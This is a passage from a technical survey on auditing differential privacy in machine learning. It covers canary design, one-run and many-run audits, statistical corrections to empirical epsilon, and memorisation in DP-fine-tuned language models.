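The conversion rearranges the DP inequality from TPR ≤ $e^{\varepsilon}$ FPR + δ to

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack flags 500 of the first group and 10 of the second. With δ = 0.00001, the observed rates give an estimated lower bound on ε of ln(0.49999/0.01) ≈ 3.9. But chance may have inflated this estimate. The 95% confidence limits on these counts allow a TPR as low as 46.9% and an FPR as high as 1.83%, so the auditor can only conclude that ε is at least ln(0.469/0.0183), or about 3.2. The confidence level means that if auditors repeated the whole audit many times, at most 5% of their bounds would exceed the true ε.

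The number of models also limits the ε an audit can certify. An attack that made no errors on those 2,000 models could certify an ε of only 5.6, because its true FPR might still be as high as 0.37%. To certify a large ε with this formula, an auditor has to show that false positives are extremely rare, which takes very many models.

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) reduced this number by using what they knew about the algorithm. If the noise is Gaussian, the error rates at one threshold determine the whole trade-off curve, so the auditor can infer the attack's performance at false-positive rates too low to measure. In the example above, the two confidence limits give a μ of about 2.0, which corresponds to an ε of about 10 at the same δ. Without the Gaussian assumption, the same counts support a bound of only 3.2. In one of the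 paper's tests, the direct formula needed 100 million observations to approach the formal ε, while the Gaussian conversion needed 1,000.

### Attackers who see every step

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea introduced planted records to audit DP-SGD in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020). They audited logistic regression and small neural networks, and gave the attacker only the finished model. Their planted record, ClipBKD, points in the direction where the training data varies least, so few other records push the model the same way. The resulting lower bounds on ε were higher than those from ordinary membership attacks, but still well below the formal ε.

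*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) gave the attacker more power in stages. The strongest attacker saw every intermediate model and also chose the training set. When the training set was either empty or held a single record, the audit's ε nearly reached the accountant's, so nobody could lower the accountant's ε much without assuming a weaker attacker or a less extreme dataset. On ordinary CIFAR-10 data, however, the audit measured an ε below 1 when the formal ε was 8, even though the attacker still saw every step and could insert gradients.

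The 2023 paper closed most of that gap. Its strongest attacker inserts a canary gradient that is zero in every coordinate but one, where it equals the clipping limit C. Other records barely affect any single coordinate of a large network, so the attacker only has to distinguish the canary from the noise. At each step, the attacker compares the noisy gradient sum with the canary gradient. Every step yields one observation with the canary and one without, so the audit needs two training runs instead of thousands. A composition calculation then converts the leakage per step into an ε for the whole run.

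Nasr and colleagues converted their observations into ε in several ways. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 network:

| Formal ε | Direct formula | Trade-off curve | Trade-off curve with Bayesian limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

The last column stays within about 13% of the formal ε. The training data made little difference. At a formal ε of 8, the audit measured an ε of 6.94 on shopping records and 7.12 on images of random pixels with random labels.

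Attackers often can't insert gradients, so the paper also tested an attacker who sees every training step but can only add an image to the training data. The attacker adjusts the image until its gradient is nearly at right angles to the average gradient of the training data. For one network design, the bounds stayed close to the formal ε up to about 10, but for a simpler design they were much lower. The first 250 steps gave a higher bound than all 2,500, so the image became harder to detect as training went on.

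When the attacker saw only the final model, the bound fell to about 1.6 at a formal ε of 8. That audit used 1,000 models trained with a blank or mislabelled image and 1,000 trained without it. It detected no leakage on the random images.

### Attackers who see only the final model

The drop from 7.09 to 1.6 could mean that hiding the intermediate models protects the canary, or that the attack on the final model was weak. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) showed that a better-designed audit can find much more leakage in the final model.

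Annamalai and De Cristofaro raised the empirical epsilon by choosing the weights from which training starts. Earlier audits had used random weights, but the DP guarantee holds for any starting weights. Annamalai and De Cristofaro first trained the network without privacy on separate data of the same kind, so it already predicted ordinary records well when private training began. Those records therefore had short gradients from the first private step onwards, while the canary, a blank image, still had a long one. On MNIST, five passes of this non-private training cut the average length of the clipped gradients from 1.00 to 0.51 and raised the empirical epsilon from 3.41 to 6.48.

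Each figure below is the average of five audits, and each audit used 100 models with the canary and 100 without.

| Formal ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, chosen start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, chosen start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

With training sets of only 1,000 records, the bounds at ε = 10 rose to 7.21 for MNIST and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. The bounds at ε = 1 and 2 are low partly because 200 models are too few to reliably detect a small difference in error rates.

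*The Last Iterate Advantage* found that planted gradients were much easier to detect when all the other gradients were zero. Well-chosen initial model parameters bring real training closer to that case.

Audits that choose the starting weights can resemble real use, because developers often fine-tune a public model on private data. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also audited a large public image model after training only its last layer with differential privacy. At a formal ε of 10, the audit's lower bound on ε was above 8, whether that layer's starting weights were random or chosen. The model classified more than 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so high audit results can also occur in useful models.

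All of these audits used the full dataset at every step, which removes the protection of random batches. The linear-loss formula predicts high bounds in that case. Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether an audit can come as close to the formal ε when training uses small random batches. The gap that Cebere and colleagues found for small batches with inserted gradients remained even when they also designed the loss function to help the attacker.

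### Audits from a single training run

Training hundreds of copies of a large network takes too much compute. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that uses many canaries in a single run instead of one canary across many runs. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model, and scores every canary. The auditor then guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and can decline to guess about the rest.

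If δ is zero, each guess is right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the accuracy limit for any membership attack. At ε = 2 that is 88%, so out of 1,000 guesses the auditor should get at most about 881 right on average. Suppose 900 are right. An algorithm with ε = 2 would produce 900 or more correct guesses only about 3% of the time, so the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is above 2. The paper's main theorem shows that this calculation remains valid when all the canaries share one model, apart from a small correction for δ.

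With a CIFAR-10 network and an attacker who saw every step, Steinke and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.8 at a formal ε of 4. Later methods extracted more from the same kind of run. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, compared three of them on a network trained with 5,000 canaries at a formal ε of 8:

| Method | Empirical ε |
|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues (2023) | 3.33 |
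| Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) | 4.70 |
| Agrawal and colleagues (2026) | 6.65 |

The first two methods reduce each canary's score to a guess, which discards information about how strong the evidence was. Agrawal and colleagues keep the scores. Each score is the sum of small noisy measurements from thousands of steps, so it roughly follows a normal distribution. They fit one distribution to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones, then calculate ε from the pair. With 100 canaries, they obtained a higher bound than the other methods did with nearly 2,500.

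All three figures describe the same training procedure at the same formal ε, so the rise from 3.33 to 6.65 comes entirely from better analysis. A better attack can also raise the bound. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) changed how it scored the canaries and raised the one-run bound on CIFAR-10 models by up to three times in some settings.

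Researchers disagree about how close a single run can get to the true ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that one-run audits of some algorithms seem to stay below the true value however much data the auditor collects, whereas many-run audits can approach it. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether each canary is included, and the algorithm publishes only whether the number included is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the other tosses can work out the last one, so the algorithm has no finite ε. The one-run auditor knows none of the tosses and can do no better than chance on any canary.

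*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports bounds close to the formal ε in several settings, so the limitation may not matter for every algorithm. But *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) reports that one-run bounds are still well below the formal ε when attackers see only the final model. It also found that correcting a statistical error lowers some published one-run bounds by 13% to 34%.

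### Choosing a canary

The choice of canary can change the result as much as the choice of attacker. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, tried three canaries on networks trained at a formal ε of 10, using only the final model. On CIFAR-10, a mislabeled photograph gave an empirical epsilon of 0.47, a photograph altered slightly until a model misclassified it gave 1.14, and ClipBKD gave 2.93. On MNIST, the same canaries gave 2.45, 3.03 and 3.46.

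For language models, a canary must be unusual enough to stand out but regular enough for the model to learn. Mitchell and colleagues produced such canaries with a language model, which writes by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or part of a word) according to each token's probability. Raising a setting called the temperature makes these probabilities more equal, so unlikely tokens appear more often.

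Mitchell and colleagues asked the model for a realistic internal email from an American energy company around the year 2000, and sampled at temperatures from 0.8 to 3. At 0.8, the model could produce an ordinary message about a delayed propane delivery. At 2, an email might open with plausible business talk and then turn into fragments of several languages. At 3, most of the text was nonsense.

The best temperature depended on how much the model could learn. The paper mostly used LoRA, a method that fine-tunes small added matrices instead of all the weights. In tests without DP noise, with each canary repeated ten times, the smallest matrices memorised the more natural emails best, at temperatures of 0.8 and 1, while larger ones memorised stranger text best, at a temperature of 2. A model that could change all its weights memorised purely random tokens fully, but these tokens made weak canaries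 for LoRA, so the most extreme outlier is not always the most exposed record.

### A language model with very little noise

In the test with DP, Mitchell and colleagues compared these canaries with five older types:

- random tokens;
- real company emails held back from training;
- the start of a real email with an ending written by a language model;
- a pair of tokens that never occur together in the training data, repeated 30 times;
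- a template filled with invented personal details, such as a name, age and address.

For each type of canary, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on company emails, using the low-noise setup described earlier (σ = 1/256). They inserted 3,000 canaries once each and held out another 3,000 of the same type for comparison. The attack scored each canary by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability.

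The paper treats an empirical μ above 1.35 as concerning leakage. At 1.35, an attack can identify 75% of the inserted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the others. For these error rates, the direct formula gives an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, while the Gaussian conversion gives about 6.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. On a Gaussian curve, the same μ means a TPR of about 16% at 1% FPR, roughly what attacks achieved on Brännvall's CIFAR-10 model when it was trained without noise.

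After 2,700 steps, when the private model predicted new emails as well as the non-private one, only canaries sampled from the language model exceeded the threshold. An auditor who used any of the five older types would have found no concerning leakage at a noise level that gives a typical email a formal μ of about 572.

Mitchell and colleagues also audited the models after about half as many steps, when only the canaries sampled at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 were still above the threshold. Even this tiny amount of noise made the attack much less successful than it was against models trained for equally long without noise. As in the earlier finding, a little noise removes much of the measurable signal, even for strong canaries, but the remaining signal can still exceed the threshold.

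The test covers one dataset, one small model and two noise levels, one of them zero. It shows that the choice of canary can determine whether an audit finds a problem, but not how leakage changes as ε grows. The measured μ was still far below 572. Either the audit missed most of what an ideal attacker could learn, or the final model reveals much less than the full sequence of training steps.

### When a flat result comes from the test

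The bounds measured by the strongest audits rise with ε. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the bound rose from 0.95 to 13.95 as the formal ε rose from 1 to 16. Over a similar range, from 0.1 to 8, the four ordinary attacks of Bao and Bindschaedler stayed at chance on models trained on the same kind of photographs. Their flat results therefore can't show that the worst-case privacy loss had stopped growing. In many cases, measured leakage stays flat because the test is too weak to detect the change.

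The table of starting weights shows the same contrast within one study. On CIFAR-10, raising the formal ε from 4 to 10 raised the empirical ε from 0.20 to 0.69 with random starting weights, and from 1.43 to 4.96 with chosen ones. An auditor who saw only the random-start results might conclude that relaxing the privacy budget adds almost no leakage.

But the stronger audits don't only change the attack. They also plant a gradient in place of an ordinary photograph, or choose the network's starting weights instead of setting them at random, which changes how it trains. An ordinary record in an ordinary run may actually leak almost the same amount at ε = 4 and ε = 10, just as the typical record's exposure in the noisy-average example hardly changed over part of the range.

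The audits also don't cover the range where Brännvall found a plateau, with ε in the thousands and millions. The nearest evidence comes from models that Nasr and colleagues trained with clipping but no noise, so no finite ε applies. Using only the final model and a planted image, the audit returned an empirical ε between 23 and 41, depending on the clipping limit, compared with about 1.6 at a formal ε of 8. With 2,000 models, the audit could have returned at most 44. An audit with a planted image can therefore detect a large difference between strong noise and none, but none of these studies used a strong audit to measure how leakage changes between those two points.

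### Do real people resemble canaries?

A critic could accept every audit result above and still doubt that we can learn much from it about the people in a real dataset. No real photograph produces a gradient that is zero in all but one coordinate, and few people write emails that break down into several languages.

The objection is strongest against inserted gradients. Modi and colleagues point out that a developer who computes all the gradients and keeps the intermediate models secret rules out this attack. In federated learning, however, participants can see the model's updates during training and may be able to submit their own gradients.

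Defenders of audits reply that the canary doesn't need to be typical, because the guarantee covers every possible record. To find out whether the formal ε could be lowered, an auditor has to test the worst case. The near-matches show that ε can't be lowered much for an attacker who sees every step. However, a worst-case test doesn't show how exposed an ordinary patient or customer is.

Real datasets also contain outliers, and developers rarely know in advance which records they are. Mislabelled photographs, for example, are often used as canaries, but they are also common mistakes in real data. The emails that Mitchell and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 read much like real ones, yet they exceeded the threshold in the shorter run. Canaries like these can represent an unusual customer or employee far better than a crafted gradient can.

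The held-back company emails give the critic some support. They were real messages from the same source as the training data, and they stayed below the threshold in both runs. That is reassuring about ordinary emails as a group, but a few unusual ones among the 3,000 could still have leaked more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that canaries close to the private data may be better for reassuring users that data like theirs is safe, while more unusual canaries show the risk to the most identifiable records. A developer needs both kinds to assess the risk to typical users and to the most identifiable records.

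Modi and colleagues tested a version of DP-SGD that drops outliers during training. After each pass over the data, it removes the few records in each class with the most extreme gradients, up to about 10% of the training set in total. The formal ε stays the same because the score used to drop a record depends only on that record and the privately trained model. At a formal ε of 10 on CIFAR-10, the empirical ε measured with the ClipBKD attack fell from 2.93 to 0, and test accuracy barely changed.

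The filter may have made the model safer, at least for records that look like canaries. Or it may have removed the canaries that these audits rely on while leaving other records exposed. Modi and colleagues accept that either is possible and that deciding between them will take new kinds of canary. Dropping unusual records also means that the model learns less about the people they describe, who are the people the filter is meant to protect.

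## What a near-chance result can miss

Researchers test even strong attacks on a limited number of records, and they usually average the results. Both practices can make a leaky model look safe.

### Chance variation and hidden outliers

Suppose an auditor attacks a model that leaks nothing, using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The ranking is then pure luck and the AUC is 0.5 on average. With m members and n non-members, its standard error is

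$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,m\,n}} ,$$

which is about 0.013 here. About 95% of such tests would give an AUC between 0.475 and 0.525, so a value in that range isn't evidence of leakage. For the 13 members and 103 non-members in the NIST soybean data, the corresponding range is 0.33 to 0.67.

TPR at 1% FPR depends on the scores of the ten or so highest-scoring non-members, so chance alone can move it from about 0.3% to 2%. The attacks on Do and Alabi's private diffusion models had a similar spread, from 0.2% to 1.8%.

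Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 members are fully exposed, so the attack ranks them above every non-member, and that the other 990 are perfectly safe, so each outranks half the non-members on average. The AUC is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. This is only 0.005 above chance, less than half a standard error, so it would be indistinguishable from noise.

TPR at 1% FPR would roughly double to 2%, which is still barely distinguishable from chance. The exposure becomes clear only at zero FPR, where the attack identifies at least 1% of members. Without leakage, the chance that ten or more members outrank every non-member is about one in 1,000.

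Testing more records can make the AUC even less informative. If the same ten exposed people are among 10,000 members tested against 10,000 non-members, they raise the AUC by only 0.0005, about an eighth of the new standard error.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr give an extreme example called "name and shame", an algorithm that outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training data and 0 otherwise. It has no finite ε and gives that person no privacy. Yet in a test on 2,000 records, the average TPR of any attack would exceed its FPR by at most 0.05 percentage points. Measuring TPR at a low FPR doesn't help either when only one person is exposed, because the top-ranked record is a member half the time by chance.

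Testing only a sample of the members can also miss people who are exposed. If an attack confidently identifies none of 1,000 randomly chosen members, it could still identify up to 0.3% of all members, at 95% confidence, or 3,000 people in a dataset of a million. A flat average close to chance therefore doesn't show that every person is protected.

### Testing the most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues measured how unevenly training without DP exposes real photographs. They used 20,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of 50,000 photographs. LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR was 4% when they pooled all the photographs, as most studies do. They also calculated this rate for each photograph separately, measuring how often the attack recognised it across the models trained on it while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other models. The rate for the most exposed photograph was 99.9%.

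The most exposed photographs were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual. They included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land.

Estimating a 0.1% false-positive rate for a single record takes thousands of models, so the paper proposes a test that needs only 64. It uses 500 canaries, each included in the training data of half the models. Using the 500 most exposed real photographs as canaries would give a true-positive rate of only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few. Randomly mislabelled photographs gave a rate close to the 99.9% for the single most exposed photograph.

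Aerni and colleagues used this test on five defences that give no formal guarantee and on DP-SGD with very little noise. The table shows TPR at 0.1% FPR, first for standard LiRA on random photographs and then for canaries and attacks chosen to suit each defence.

| Training method | ε | Test accuracy | TPR, random photographs | TPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
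| Randomised confidence scores (HAMP) | none | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| Training loss kept above a floor (RelaxLoss) | none | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Learning from models that never saw the record (SELENA) | none | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Learning image features without labels (MoCo) | none | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Learning from synthetic images (DFKD) | none | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD | about 3,600 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
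| DP-SGD | about 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | about 1.1 billion | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DFKD looked like the safest of the five defences on random photographs, but it leaked almost the most on canaries. It trains one model on the private data, then trains a second on synthetic images labelled by the first. The second model, which is the one released, is never trained on private photographs, but information about mislabelled ones still reaches it.

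HAMP shows why the attack has to suit the defence. It replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep only the order of the classes, which hides most of the signal LiRA uses. Aerni and colleagues instead checked whether the model still gave the right label for 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image. This attack almost tripled the TPR on random photographs.

Developers of defences without a formal privacy guarantee usually compare them with DP-SGD at an ε of 8 or less, where DP-SGD is much less accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, and that these defences should be compared with DP-SGD tuned to the same accuracy, even if the resulting ε is meaningless. In that comparison, DP-SGD leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five defences on canaries. DP-SGD lost this advantage when they aimed for higher accuracy, because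 SELENA was more accurate and leaked less than the last DP-SGD model.

These DP-SGD models also add evidence on saturation at ε values in the thousands and millions, which the strong audits described earlier didn't cover. The TPR on canaries rose only from 2.7% to 9.5% as ε grew about 50,000-fold. It then jumped to 63.2% when ε grew another sixfold, while the TPR on random photographs rose only from 2.2% to 4.8%. Testing only ordinary photographs would have shown little sign of that jump. But ε may not be the only cause of these changes, because the last model also trained for 25 passes over the data instead of 16, and the first model used much larger batches than the other two.

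Dorseuil and colleagues later developed a score for finding exposed records that requires only the trained model. They extended their analysis of linear regression to neural networks, using the fact that most networks have a linear last layer. The score is high for records that the last layer fits badly and whose internal representation is unusual. It was better than a record's loss or gradient length at finding the records most exposed to state-of-the-art attacks.

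Dorseuil and colleagues suggest using the score as a first filter, for example to choose canaries. They advise against simply deleting the records it finds, because earlier research showed that removing the most exposed records often exposes others. The outlier filter that Modi and colleagues tested raises the same concern.

### The highest epsilon an audit can return

One-run audits, like many-run audits, have a highest possible result, which depends on the number of guesses. Suppose an auditor uses the one-run method of Steinke and colleagues and gets all r guesses right. Ignoring δ, the probability of this under an algorithm with privacy parameter ε is at most $\left(e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})\right)^{r}$. The auditor can rule out a given ε at 95% confidence only if that probability is below 5%, so the highest possible result is about ln(r/3).

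| Guesses, all correct | Highest empirical ε |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 66,000 | 10.0 |

An algorithm that published its whole training set would get an empirical ε of only 3.5 from an audit with 100 canaries, and a reader could mistake that for reasonable protection. Each additional unit of ε takes 2.7 times as many canaries. Certifying an ε of 20 would take about 1.5 billion canaries, so this kind of audit can't distinguish an ε of 10,000 from an ε of a million. Assuming Gaussian noise raises the largest ε an audit can report, but there is still a limit.

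Adding canaries can also reduce the model's accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 audit by Steinke and colleagues, 5,000 canaries lowered it from 78% to 76% at a formal ε of 8. The highest ε an audit with that many canaries could report is about 7.4, but this one reported 3.5. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, give two reasons why one-run audits fall short.

One reason is that converting guesses to ε with a method that uses only ε and δ gives bounds well below the true ε when the noise is Gaussian. The same happens in many-run audits. Xiang and colleagues instead compare the error rate with the whole trade-off curve, which gave bounds close to the formal guarantee in their tests on Gaussian noise.

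The other reason is interference between canaries. Xiang and colleagues treat each canary's inclusion as one bit sent through a noisy channel. The training algorithm supplies the noise, and the attacker tries to read the bit. If 1,000 canaries each add 1 to the same published count, the auditor can't tell from that one number which canaries were included. If the algorithm instead publishes 1,000 noisy counts, each affected by only one canary, the auditor gets 1,000 independent measurements. A one-run audit therefore needs at least as many independent sources of noise as canaries.

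A large network can meet this condition if the auditor inserts gradients that each affect a different weight. Even then, when Xiang and colleagues audited DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 canaries, their bounds stayed below the formal ε. The audit's design can therefore account for an unknown part of the gap between empirical and formal ε, even when the attack looks strong.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

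A common statistical shortcut instead makes leakage look too high. Many auditors compute a bound on ε at every score threshold and report the highest. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too high, and picking the highest tends to select one that is too high by chance. The reported bound no longer has 95% confidence.

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* tests this on simulated Gaussian noise, for which the true privacy loss is known. With μ = 2 and 1,000 scores each with and without the canary, 8.9% of the supposed 95% bounds were above the true value. Collecting more data made the problem worse, as the figure rose to 19.4% with 10,000 scores each.

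The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on half of the scores and calculate the bound from the other half. The paper recommends a version that wastes less data. The auditor divides the scores into five parts and, for each part, chooses a threshold on it and calculates a bound from the other four. The auditor then reports the highest of the five bounds. Each bound has to hold at 99% confidence so that the highest one holds at 95%.

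The paper also repeated several published audits, with and without a valid correction. The table gives the results for three of them at the lowest and highest formal ε.

| Audit repeated | Formal ε | Empirical ε, uncorrected | Empirical ε, corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 | −74% |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 | −12% |
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −93% |
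| | 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 | −15% |
| Cebere and colleagues | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 | −32% |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 | −5% |

At a large formal ε, the corrected audits still detect most of the leakage that the guarantee allows. At ε = 1, two of the three detect almost none, so their results barely distinguish these models from ones that leak nothing.

The correction also weakens the evidence that the formal ε is nearly tight. For formal ε values from 4 to 16, the repeated audit of Nasr and colleagues reached 78% to 88% of the formal value without the correction, but only 46% to 75% with it. The paper didn't recompute their higher Bayesian figures.

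But the drops overstate the bias because the corrections are cautious. In the simulations, the corrected bounds were too high less than 0.5% of the time, although 5% would have been acceptable. The uncorrected figures can still serve as estimates of leakage. Their weakness matters most when an auditor uses them to accuse a developer of breaking a privacy guarantee, because up to one in five correct implementations could fail the test.

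### Reporting a null result

"The attack performed no better than chance" tells readers little unless they know what the test could have detected. A useful report includes:

- The number of members and non-members, with confidence intervals for the AUC and for the TPR at a low FPR. An AUC of 0.50 from 100 records is much weaker evidence than the same figure from 100,000.
- The result of the same attack on a model trained without noise. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the private model says almost nothing about DP.
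- Separate results for the records most likely to leak, with an explanation of how the auditor chose them. Mislabelled images are a good default for ordinary image classifiers, but Aerni and colleagues found that they were weak canaries for models that learn without labels.
- What the attacker could see and how the auditor adapted the attack to the training method.
- For an audit, the ε that a perfect attack would have returned. An empirical ε of 0.5 means more if the maximum was 8 than if it was 1.
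- How the auditor chose the threshold and the method of correction. The auditor should choose the method before seeing any scores, because trying several valid methods and reporting the best result brings the selection bias back.
- The private model's accuracy, so that readers can tell whether it had learned enough to leak anything.

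## Models with the same epsilon can leak different amounts

Even a careful test describes only the model tested. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD under many training settings, all calibrated to the same ε and δ. Some models revealed most of the secrets in their training data, while others revealed few. Hu and colleagues call this spread empirical privacy variance.

### The experiment

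Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the small and large versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on 33,508 emails from the American energy company Enron. They also fine-tuned Llama-2, a newer and larger model, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They checked that neither model had seen its fine-tuning data during pre-training. Such overlap can undermine privacy despite DP, according to *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026).

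For each ε from 1 to 16, they varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and adjusted the noise to keep ε at that value. They tried 23 combinations for the small GPT-2 and at least 60 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, with three or four runs of each. They discarded any model with less than 90% of the best model's improvement over the pre-trained one, because a model that has learned nothing from its training data can't leak any of it.

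The Enron secrets were 13 strings, such as email signatures with phone numbers. The TOFU secrets were the genres in which 52 of the authors write. Three scores measured how well a model had memorised them:

- The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is the length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model write it. If a 10-token prompt produces a 30-token signature, the ACR is 3.
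- The verbatim memorisation ratio (VMR) is the share of attempts in which the model, given the start of a secret, completes it exactly.
- The attribute inference ratio (AIR) is the share of authors whose genre appears in at least one of ten answers to the question of what they write.

The pre-trained Llama-2 had an AIR of 13.5% from guessing alone. Models fine-tuned without DP scored 100%, because Hu and colleagues kept only the genres that such models always reproduced. This selection makes memorisation look more common than it is, but it applied equally to every private model, so it can't explain the differences between them.

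Those differences were large. On a version of TOFU enlarged fourfold with paraphrases, some models with 7 billion weights revealed more than 80% of the genres at ε = 8, while others revealed little about them. The table shows the standard deviations of the ACR for the Enron models. The settings columns compare different combinations of batch size, steps and learning rate, and the seeds columns compare repeated runs of the same combination.

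| ε | Small GPT-2, settings | Small GPT-2, seeds | Large GPT-2, settings | Large GPT-2, seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The spread between settings grows with ε and with model size, and little of it comes from chance. Each setting's score for the small GPT-2 is an average of four runs, which halves the random variation, so chance accounts for only about 5% of the variance between settings at ε = 8 and about a quarter at ε = 1. Scoring each model by its most exposed secret, instead of the average over all secrets, left the main findings unchanged.

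### Which settings raise memorisation

Hu and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the memorisation score on the logarithms of the three settings to separate their effects. They used 92 runs of the small GPT-2 at ε = 4 and 114 runs of Llama-2 at ε = 16. A larger coefficient means doubling the setting raises the score more.

| Setting | Coefficient, Enron (ACR) | Coefficient, TOFU (AIR) |
|---|---|---|
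| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |

All three raise memorisation, and the learning rate has the strongest effect per doubling. Doubling it adds about 0.35 to the ACR if the logarithms are natural. Over the whole range tested in the TOFU experiments, however, the number of steps had a somewhat larger effect, because it varied sixteenfold while the learning rate varied fourfold.

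A larger batch or a longer run requires more noise to keep ε fixed, but memorisation rose even with that noise added. Changing the learning rate requires no change in noise, because the privacy accountant doesn't use it to calculate ε.

The learning rate also affects memorisation without DP. In *TRAP* (2026), models trained in small steps stayed near chance on a memorisation test despite many more passes over the data, while the models that memorised had taken full-sized steps. The number of updates can also matter more than the noise. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) studied small language models trained on records of security incidents. Memorisation of canaries fell sharply, mostly because larger batches cut the number of updates to an eighth. DP-SGD reduced it only slightly further, although earlier comparisons had attributed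 the whole effect to DP-SGD.

Developers usually tune DP-SGD for accuracy at a fixed ε, and the standard advice is to use large batches, many steps and a high learning rate. Hu and colleagues point out that this advice also increases memorisation. They propose three rules for choosing between settings with the same ε, without having to measure memorisation:

1. If the product of batch size, steps and learning rate is the same, choose the lower learning rate.
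2. If the learning rate and the product of batch size and steps are the same, choose the larger batch and fewer steps.
3. If one setting is no higher than the other on all three and lower on at least one, choose it.

For example, a run might use a batch size of 1,024, 64 steps and a learning rate of 0.001. Doubling the steps to 128 and halving the learning rate to 0.0005 keeps the first product constant, so the longer run is better under the first rule. Under the second rule, a batch size of 2,048 for 64 steps at the lower learning rate is better still.

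The full procedure applies the rules in this order to all models that are accurate enough, then picks the least accurate one left. In nearly all tests, it picked models that memorised less than both the most accurate and the least accurate candidates. The tests included values of ε and model sizes that the regressions did not, but used the same two sources of text, so the rules may not carry over to very different data.

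### Whether one test can vouch for a smaller epsilon

Hu and colleagues conclude that ε can't be used to certify a model, because a smaller ε doesn't always mean less leakage with DP-SGD. Suppose a regulator tests a model at ε = 8, finds almost no memorised secrets, and approves every model with an ε of 8 or less. A model trained at ε = 4 with a high learning rate might leak more than the tested model did, despite its stricter guarantee. The regulator's rule would work for the noisy hospital count, where a smaller ε always means more noise and less leakage.

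That conclusion is too broad, because every DP-SGD model with a given ε and δ satisfies the limits on membership inference that follow from them, whatever its learning rate. A regulator who chooses ε because those limits are acceptable doesn't need to extrapolate from a test. The argument does apply to anyone who accepts a loose ε because attacks failed on some model with that ε. At ε = 8, the formal limits allow a great deal of leakage, so that person is relying mostly on a test result measured with one combination of settings.

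A limit on the memorisation score itself would also solve the regulator's problem, because it would hold for all settings. Hu and colleagues note that no such limit is generally available for measures like the ACR. For scores that run from 0 to 1, *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) derives a limit from the DP guarantee. This limit depends heavily on how many records contain the secret.

### Secrets that appear in several records

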